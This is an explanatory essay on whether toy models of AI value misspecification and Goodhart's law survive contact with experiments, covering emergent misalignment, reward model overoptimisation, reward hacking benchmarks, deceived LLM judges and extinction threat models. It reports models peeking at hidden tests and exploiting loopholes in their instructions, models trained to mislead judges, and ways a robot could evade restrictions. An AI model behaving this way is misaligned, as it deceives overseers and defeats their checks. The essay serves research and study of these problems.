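*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models often act differently from their stated preferences. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having models perform the tasks they chose. They also found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Preferences therefore seem to influence which task a model picks, though perhaps not how hard it works.

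The evidence supports the assumption that a utility function can summarise many of a trained model's choices, and suggests that the summary becomes more accurate as models improve. It counts against the stronger assumption, which toy models need, that everything the agent does serves the function. It also provides little information about the combining rule. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility often followed the logarithm of a quantity, such as the number of lives saved in one country. In the earlier sunlight example, an AI with logarithmic values gave people a share. But the curves Mazeika and colleagues found describe one good at a time and come from hypothetical choices, so they don't show how a model would divide real resources between several goods.

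### Whether errors stay in one component

Yudkowsky's hypothetical agent lacks boredom but has every other human value. Work on *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, suggests that errors in real systems are often less isolated. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

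One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character, or persona, the model plays. A certain kind of person writes careless or malicious code, and a model that has learned from human text may respond to training on such code by becoming more like that person in general. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such changes spread by comparing how often each fine-tuned model showed the trained persona in the area of its training and elsewhere. When both rates are converted into distances on a bell curve, the results for models of different sizes and families, including Qwen and Llama, lie approximately on the same straight line.

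Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of questions in the trained area and 16% of questions elsewhere. If further training raises the first figure to 84%, the second rises to 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Such changes reduced the spread to other areas mainly by making the model learn less of what it was supposed to learn.

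*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines a different kind of spread, from one prompt to another. Developers often fine-tune a model with an instruction at the start of each conversation, and the new behaviour may or may not appear without that instruction. The paper proposes that the behaviour spreads further when the persona under the instruction is close, in the model's internal representations, to its default persona. Two experiments support this. One used earlier fine-tuning without any instruction, and the other trained the model to respond to unrelated text in the same way with and without the instruction. Both reduced the distance from the default persona, and behaviour learned in later training then spread more widely.

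This makes it less plausible that training would get nearly everything right and leave out a single value, but it doesn't by itself make the result safer. A mistake in a narrow set of examples could damage honesty, kindness and respect for the law together, which is worse than losing one of them. Such an error would be easier to find, though, because general hostility, unlike the spike in Cross and colleagues' models, will sooner or later show in conversation.

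Corrections may spread too, because the persona explanation isn't specific to bad behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. If that is typical, developers don't have to correct every component separately, just as the user of the Outcome Pump wouldn't have to list every exception for a rescuer who already shared their values.

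Components are still partly separable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned only in its later layers could learn the unsafe behaviour just as strongly in the trained area while showing less of it elsewhere. In the illustration above, halving the slope would lower the rate elsewhere from 50% to about 31%. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments were mostly helpful but still avoided unwelcome truths, which looks like a specific flaw. All of this concerns values that training changed, not values that no training example ever tested, which are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

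### How a proxy behaves under pressure

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy model, a website first improved and then got worse as its system maximised a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced a similar pattern with real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, which served as proxies.

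They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far either method moved the answers from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

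Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws lower it later. In the first formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it does so at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy's score kept rising as the gold score fell.

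Gao and his co-authors proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher gold scores before the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and his co-authors found no such clean law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same type of curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

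Gao and colleagues also worked out what kind of error could cause the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. If they vary equally, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of real improvement on average. This gain never turns into a loss, so the decline requires a different kind of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one possibility. It treats a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus bias, meaning systematic preferences such as a liking for long answers. Training can keep making answers longer well after the extra length has stopped improving them.

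*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that fits how people choose proxies in practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, produces. *Reward hacking* occurs if a system that optimises the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. In one example, a few self-driving cars try to improve traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. With human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a system that maximised average speed blocked the entrances to the motorway, so the cars already on it moved freely and the rest waited indefinitely.

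All five test cases were simulated. In the pandemic case, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, which makes it a subset proxy. In the diabetes case, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Case | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with a penalty for departing from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
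| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model with RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every case, unrestricted optimisation was worse than ordinary behaviour, and restricted optimisation was better. The penalty in the last column grows with the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, here applied to the states and actions a system encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the correlation is r, then

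true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with each improvement measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For instance, if r is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy improves by 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.63. If χ² is 10, the same improvement in the proxy guarantees nothing. This puts a number on the idea that a proxy is trustworthy only near the behaviour for which somebody chose it. The results in the table are somewhat flattering, however, because they use the best strength of penalty for each case, and finding it required knowing the true reward.

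Newer tests with stronger models measure cheating instead of a full curve. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gave models 89 computer tasks in which they could look at hidden solutions or tests. Depending on the set-up and prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 0% to 34.5% of completed runs, and GLM-5.2 in 3.4% to 44.9%. In one run, the instructions prohibited GLM-5.2 from reading a folder's contents, and it reasoned that *running* the files might still be allowed, a loophole much like those in Yudkowsky's patched wishes.

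*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining figures from different tests, since each test offers different opportunities to cheat, but it considers one comparison within this benchmark suggestive. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek produced by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. One would expect this difference if stronger pressure to raise a score encourages cheating, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

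### Language models as judges

Barnett expected that people could use a language model's judgement as an adequate human value function. Developers now do something similar when they use language models to score answers in training, so there is evidence about how reliable those scores remain when another model is trained to maximise them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied Gao et al.'s design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, from 0 to 9, and then trained three other language models to get high scores from these smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum of 9 from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using larger models as the imitation judges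 delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful model had learned to write text that misled judges instead of helping users. It misled the gold judge despite warnings in that judge's instructions. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1 on a different benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

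A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted these results. A judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 on that test and a smaller judge that did reason scored 85.9, but only training with the smaller judge produced high gold scores. Cross and colleagues described this weakness of random testing in theory.

The result also affects how to read the earlier curves, because Gao and his co-authors could measure true reward only with another model. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, at least one of them must be measuring quality inaccurately. But the answers may still be bad when both scores rise, as they did here.

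Optimizing a proxy does not always help, even at first. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against a fixed language model that marked their answers without seeing the correct ones, and found no true improvement. It also describes work on school mathematics in which a judge approved more and more answers while the share of correct ones stayed flat. Early gains probably depend on whether improving the answers is easier than fooling the judge.

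The experiments therefore support the toy models' claim that strong optimisation of a reasonable proxy can make things worse, and often does. They don't support the claim that outcomes always improve at first and then decline. They also weaken Barnett's proposal, because they support the worry that a language model that gives sensible answers about ethics could still be a bad target for another model to maximise. This is less of a concern for someone who only wants advice from the language model, or who keeps the optimiser close to ordinary behaviour.

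### Whether today's systems are a guide to stronger ones

One could object that this evidence matters little because the arguments concern far more capable systems. A system with a bad goal may behave well only while it is weak, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose goal was smiles.

Liu and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support. The scores of models trained with the reasoning judges rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, probably because the models had discovered effective ways to fool the judge. Anyone who had studied the models only at step 500 would have missed this change.

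Researchers can compare weaker and stronger systems to see which way things are changing. Preferences become more consistent as systems improve, so the toy models' agents describe future systems somewhat better than present ones. Other trends are less worrying. Gao and colleagues expected that a larger language model might exploit a flawed reward model more, but one with 6 billion parameters did so about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. These are only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Trends can also break, but anyone who predicts a break needs a reason, such as a strategy that becomes available only above some level of ability.

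The objection also applies to pessimistic evidence. Someone who dismisses the good behaviour of current models because they are weak can't simply treat emergent misalignment in the same models as a sign of what is coming. The two cases differ somewhat, because a failure in a weak system shows that the failure doesn't require great ability, while good behaviour in a weak system leaves open what it would do with more options. But failures can become rarer as developers learn to train against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated in 0.6% of cases on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved more of the tasks, was never caught cheating.

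## How to tell whether a simplification carries the conclusion

Experiments on trained systems show that some assumptions of toy models of value are false. That counts against a model only if the false assumption is load-bearing. Five steps help to find out whether it is:

1. State the exact conclusion and how strong it is.
2. List the assumptions and decide what each one is for.
3. Replace one assumption at a time with something more realistic.
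4. See whether the conclusion survives, weakens or reverses.
5. If it changes, ask whether the real case has the property that changed it.

Most of this comes from biology and economics, where people have argued about unrealistic models for decades.

### Stating the conclusion

Whether a simplification is harmless depends on the question the model is meant to answer. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gives an example from the early mathematics of evolution. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright all assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between those of constant selection at the two values, so including the variation would have complicated their models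 without helping to answer their question. Levins could not make the same assumption because he was studying how species adapt to varied environments.

The happiness-and-beauty model treats happiness as one exact number. This simplification does little harm to the conclusion that maximising happiness alone can make the world worse, but it matters a great deal to the conclusion that people would lose 36% of the best possible value.

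Small differences in wording can change the strength of a claim. The abstract of the paper by Cross and colleagues refers to conditions under which an agent with a disastrous value function "would be deployed", which readers could easily take as a prediction, but the theorems prove only that such an agent *could* pass the developers' test. Readers can also mistake what a claim is about, which is why Yudkowsky added a note to his story about the burning building more than sixteen years after he wrote it.

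### Deciding what each assumption is for

The economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic models by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981) replied in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption, and that his claim is false for all three. The table applies Musgrave's distinction to the assumption that an agent maximises its proxy perfectly.

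| Kind of assumption | What it would mean here | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility: some factor hardly affects the result | Real systems fall short of perfect maximisation, but by too little to matter | Evidence that the shortfall hardly changes the outcome |
| Domain: the theory applies only under certain conditions | The result covers only systems that come close to perfect maximisation | Evidence that somebody has built such systems or will build them |
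| Heuristic: the assumption simplifies an early stage of the theory | The modeller starts with a perfect maximiser because the mathematics is easier | A later model that drops the assumption |

Musgrave conjectured that critics can push an assumption down this list without anyone noticing. Suppose someone argues from a toy model that AI systems will eliminate whatever their developers forget to specify. A critic mentions the experiment in which language models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly. The defender replies that the result applies only to true maximisers. The critic asks whether anyone will build one, and the defender replies that the model is only a first step. Both replies may be reasonable, but they weaken the conclusion from a prediction about AI systems to a claim about what would happen if someone built a true maximiser, and then to a hope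 that later work will produce a result.

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes a related abuse in finance and economics. A model becomes a chameleon when its assumptions have only a doubtful connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. In a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014), Pfleiderer says this starts when someone builds a "bookshelf model" with terms that seem related to the real world and assumptions just plausible enough to escape immediate dismissal. The name suits a model that people present as a description of the world but defend as a mere illustration when somebody questions its assumptions. Pfleiderer rejects the idea that models shouldn't be judged by their assumptions.

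A how-possibly model like Schelling's illustrates how something could happen, so its coins and grid don't need to be realistic. It is an abuse to call a model an illustration when critics object to its assumptions, then return to the stronger claim afterwards. A modeller can prevent this by writing down in advance which assumptions are supposed to be true.

### Replacing one assumption at a time

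Levins thought no manageable model could maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. He recommended using several models of the same problem that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and called a result a *robust theorem* if the models agreed on it.

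One of Richard Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broader range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of habitat and from another with a continuous range of environments. Both models ignore genetics, so he checked the result in a third that includes a simple form of inheritance.

He also gives an example of a theorem that fails this test, that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller populations on average. It follows from a standard equation for population growth,

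dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. In this equation, a high r speeds up growth when the population is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K. Nobody intended r to have that second effect. Levins notes that the result can reverse if one subtracts a term px for animals lost to predators. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 100 and p is 0.1, a species with an r of 0.2 settles at 50, and one with an r of 0.5 settles at 80. The faster breeder now has the larger population.

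The conclusion of Neth's model also depends on its lower bound on beauty, since moving that bound can turn a small gain into a large loss. Another quick test is to replace the components' names with codes. But a replacement assumption has to be more realistic than the original, because anyone can overturn a result by adding a strange enough term. Predators are common, so the reversal in Levins's example counts against the theorem.

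### A worked case: choosing the highest score

Suppose developers want outcomes with high true value but can see only a score, which equals true value plus an error. The conclusion to test is that higher-scoring outcomes are better on average, however high the score.

In the simplest model, value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value at a score of t is then t/2, as in Gao et al.'s calculation, so it rises without limit as t increases.

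We can now replace the normal error with a *heavy-tailed* one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function, even a slow one such as e^(−x/100). Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with thicker ends, is one example. About one draw in 940 from this distribution exceeds 10, compared with fewer than one in 10^23 from a standard normal distribution.

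| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, the expected value peaks at about 1 when the score is a little above 3, then falls back towards 0, the average of all outcomes before selection.

This happens because a very high score usually comes about in the most likely way. With two bell curves, the most likely way to reach 10 is a value of 5 and an error of 5, because a single draw of 10 is much rarer than two draws of 5. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 5 still occurs only about once in 3.5 million draws, but an error of about 10 is far more common. Nearly every outcome that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary value and a huge error.

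Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for developers who accept every outcome with a score of at least t. As t rises without limit, the expected value of the accepted outcomes returns to the unselected average if four conditions hold:

- Value and error are independent.
- Value has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
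- The tail of the value is much thinner than the tail of the error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the probability that value exceeds t, divided by the probability that error exceeds t, goes to zero.

The example in the table meets all four. The chance that the error exceeds t shrinks roughly as 1/t³, while the normal tail shrinks faster than any power of 1/t.

Kwa and colleagues also prove an optimistic theorem. Suppose the value has a finite average and no upper bound, and the error is independent of it, with a tail that thins out fast enough, as a normal tail does. Then the expected value of the accepted outcomes grows without limit. The original model's conclusion therefore depends on the error having a thin tail, but not on the bell curve itself.

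The tail of the value matters as well. If value and error both follow the t-distribution from the table, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected value at a score of t is again t/2. Heavy-tailed value may be realistic in some fields. Investment returns, for instance, are heavy-tailed, so an extraordinary figure may reflect an extraordinary success. The conclusion therefore depends on which tail is heavier, which can't be determined just from knowing that a score is imperfect.

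### What kind of failure this is

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error is critical. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The heavy-tailed column in the table shows the weak kind, because extreme selection loses the gains that moderate selection would have brought but doesn't push value below the starting average.

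How bad a return to the average is depends on what the average outcome is like. The same theorem applies to developers choosing among a good language model's answers and to a superintelligence choosing among possible arrangements of matter. The average answer is decent, but a return to the average arrangement of matter would be the catastrophe that extremal Goodhart describes.

A score can also stop being informative without doing any harm. In the model with two bell curves, the correlation between score and value is only about 0.14 among outcomes that score above 10. As that threshold rises, the correlation keeps shrinking, but the group's average value keeps growing. Someone who claims that a proxy "breaks down" under pressure should therefore say whether it stops distinguishing between the best candidates or stops improving the result.

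### Replacing selection with training

Choosing outcomes by their scores is itself a simplification of RLHF, which changes the language model, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. One might hope this penalty would prevent the failure.

Kwa and colleagues prove that it need not. Suppose the original model's rewards follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the table. A new model could behave as before 99% of the time and produce answers with rewards above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produced answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, its average reward would still rise by more than 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. A penalty can hardly discourage so small a change. Unless true value is heavy-tailed too, the new model is also hardly more useful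 than the old one, because the two behave almost identically.

The failure is still possible under the changed assumption, but the result is weaker because it shows only that a model with this failure exists. Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find such a model. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too.

### Letting the error depend on the value

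The optimistic theorem and the return to the average both assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens without it. Suppose that value and error follow bell curves with variances a and b (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) and covariance c. A negative c means that the error tends to be larger where value is lower. For a high threshold t, the expected value of the accepted outcomes is then approximately

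t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error. The fraction is then always positive, so stricter selection still helps. The table gives the formula's results for some other cases.

| Variance of value | Variance of error | Covariance | Expected value per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

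Dropping independence alone changes nothing here, and giving the error more variance only slows progress. Doing both reverses the conclusion, and outcomes with a score around 10 then have an expected value of about −2.5. A modeller who replaced the assumptions only one at a time would have wrongly decided that the conclusion depended on neither.

Expected value can stay bounded however high the threshold goes, even when the error has thin tails and averages zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to outcomes in that range, because only those outcomes have any error to raise their scores.

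Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong kind. Value can't fall below 0 and has an average of 1. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where value is smallest. Selecting for higher scores then pushes expected value below the average and towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner. If the probability of a large error x shrinks as 1/x², accepted outcomes have an expected value of about 0.01 at a threshold of 10. If it shrinks as 1/x³, the figure is about 0.001. When error and value were independent, a thicker tail was the greater danger, so whether an assumption makes the outcome better or worse can depend on the other assumptions.

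### Checking the real case

The last step is to check which of these models resembles a real system, much as Hesse's method involves checking which properties carry over in an analogy. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret.

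Random samples rarely include the most extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best ones were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, enormous rewards require very little KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and both reward models are small by current standards. Thin tails in the reward also suggest, but don't prove, that the error has thin tails.

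If errors have thin tails and are independent of value, more optimisation should keep helping, but Gao and his co-authors found that true reward eventually declined. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of value, since answers that exploit a reward model's errors may have features that people dislike. They add that the reward models in Gao's experiments might have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa's team tested.

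The available evidence suggests that dependence is the assumption that matters most for present-day reward models, and that the next thing to measure is whether a reward model's largest errors occur on especially bad answers.

### When every model shares the same mistake

If all the models being compared are false, it isn't obvious why their agreement should be evidence for anything. They might agree only because they share a false assumption. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this kind of agreement, called robustness, has no clear bearing on truth, and that Levins seemed to be confirming claims about nature without observing it.

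Toy models of value are open to this objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth, and Cross and colleagues all find that optimising a proxy can go badly wrong, under different conditions and with different kinds of proxy. But they all assume a fixed true utility function, and their main theorems concern optimisation taken to its limit, so their agreement can't support either assumption. Gao's experiments measure what happens under limited optimisation, but they still assume a fixed true utility function, because a fixed reward model stands in for what people want.

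Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend the practice for a more modest purpose. Economists usually can't tell in advance which idealisations do harm, so they rederive familiar results from different assumptions to find out which assumptions matter. An earlier version, *Economics as robustness analysis*, explains that if a result holds with or without a particular assumption, the falsity of that assumption is no reason to criticise the result. On this account, the models in a family are expected to share core assumptions. Comparing the models tests the other assumptions, which the modellers already know to be false, so the core assumptions need separate evidence.

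Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova later argued that models are rarely independent enough even for this, and that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni respond to both points in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). The continuing disagreement is about whether agreement between models can *confirm* a conclusion. But the procedure in this section mostly compares models to find the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and a single realistic counterexample is enough for that. If a conclusion survives every change, the assumptions that were changed were not responsible for it.

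### When a model is too simple to test the argument

All of this assumes that a toy model's simplifications can be corrected one at a time. But in *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise the worry that any model simple enough to analyse may lack the properties needed to test the argument at all.

They compare this to a disagreement about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle their dispute, however carefully they study it. The model doesn't have to be accurate in every way, but it must include the Moon's motion because Bob's argument depends on it.

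They examine an argument for what they call the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The argument has four premises: people will specify their values imperfectly; an agent with a badly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource; enough disruption would kill everyone; and restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail. They derive from each premise a condition that a model must meet, and add a general condition about accuracy.

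| Condition | Example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The modeller chose the model mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of the phenomenon | Chess as a model of war between medieval kingdoms |
| Things that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything | A virtual conference centre full of objects that nobody can alter |
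| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| The model includes at least one of four ways round restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game *Minecraft* |

Their example for the last condition is a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle:

- It could persuade a person to act for it, so the model might contain other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to what it does.
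- It could build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, so the model might let the agent copy itself.
- It could rub out the chalk or damage its own cameras, so the restrictions might be part of the world that the agent can change.
- It could discover a method that nobody foresaw, so the model might contain possibilities unknown to the designers.

Kovarik and colleagues list one more property, which a model needs only if people want to prove things with it. An outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are. Some versions of poker have this property, but the real world doesn't. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve, and none of the examples they built to separate the conditions for the four premises can be solved like this. Direct experiments might also require building dangerous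 systems. They conclude that, if the risk of extinction from AI is real, current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind it.

Neth's model is easy to solve and fails most of these conditions. Happiness and beauty are basic quantities in it, it contains no people who could die out, and the agent has no restrictions to evade. It therefore can't establish the extinction hypothesis. A model that leaves out the same things can't refute the hypothesis either, even if its powerful agent turns out to be harmless.

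The conditions are strict because they apply to a model used to evaluate the whole argument. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. For example, researchers can use the model of scores and errors to answer a precise question about selection without including extinction. Kovarik and colleagues also stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model of the rocket with a moving Moon could still fail because it leaves out the Moon's diameter. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether any real system could optimise as strongly as it requires.

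Modelling each part of a question separately brings back the problem with covariance. There, the error variance increased and value and error became dependent. Neither change alone reversed the result, but the two together did. Someone who argues about AI using a separate small model for each premise therefore also has to show that the premises don't interact in this way.
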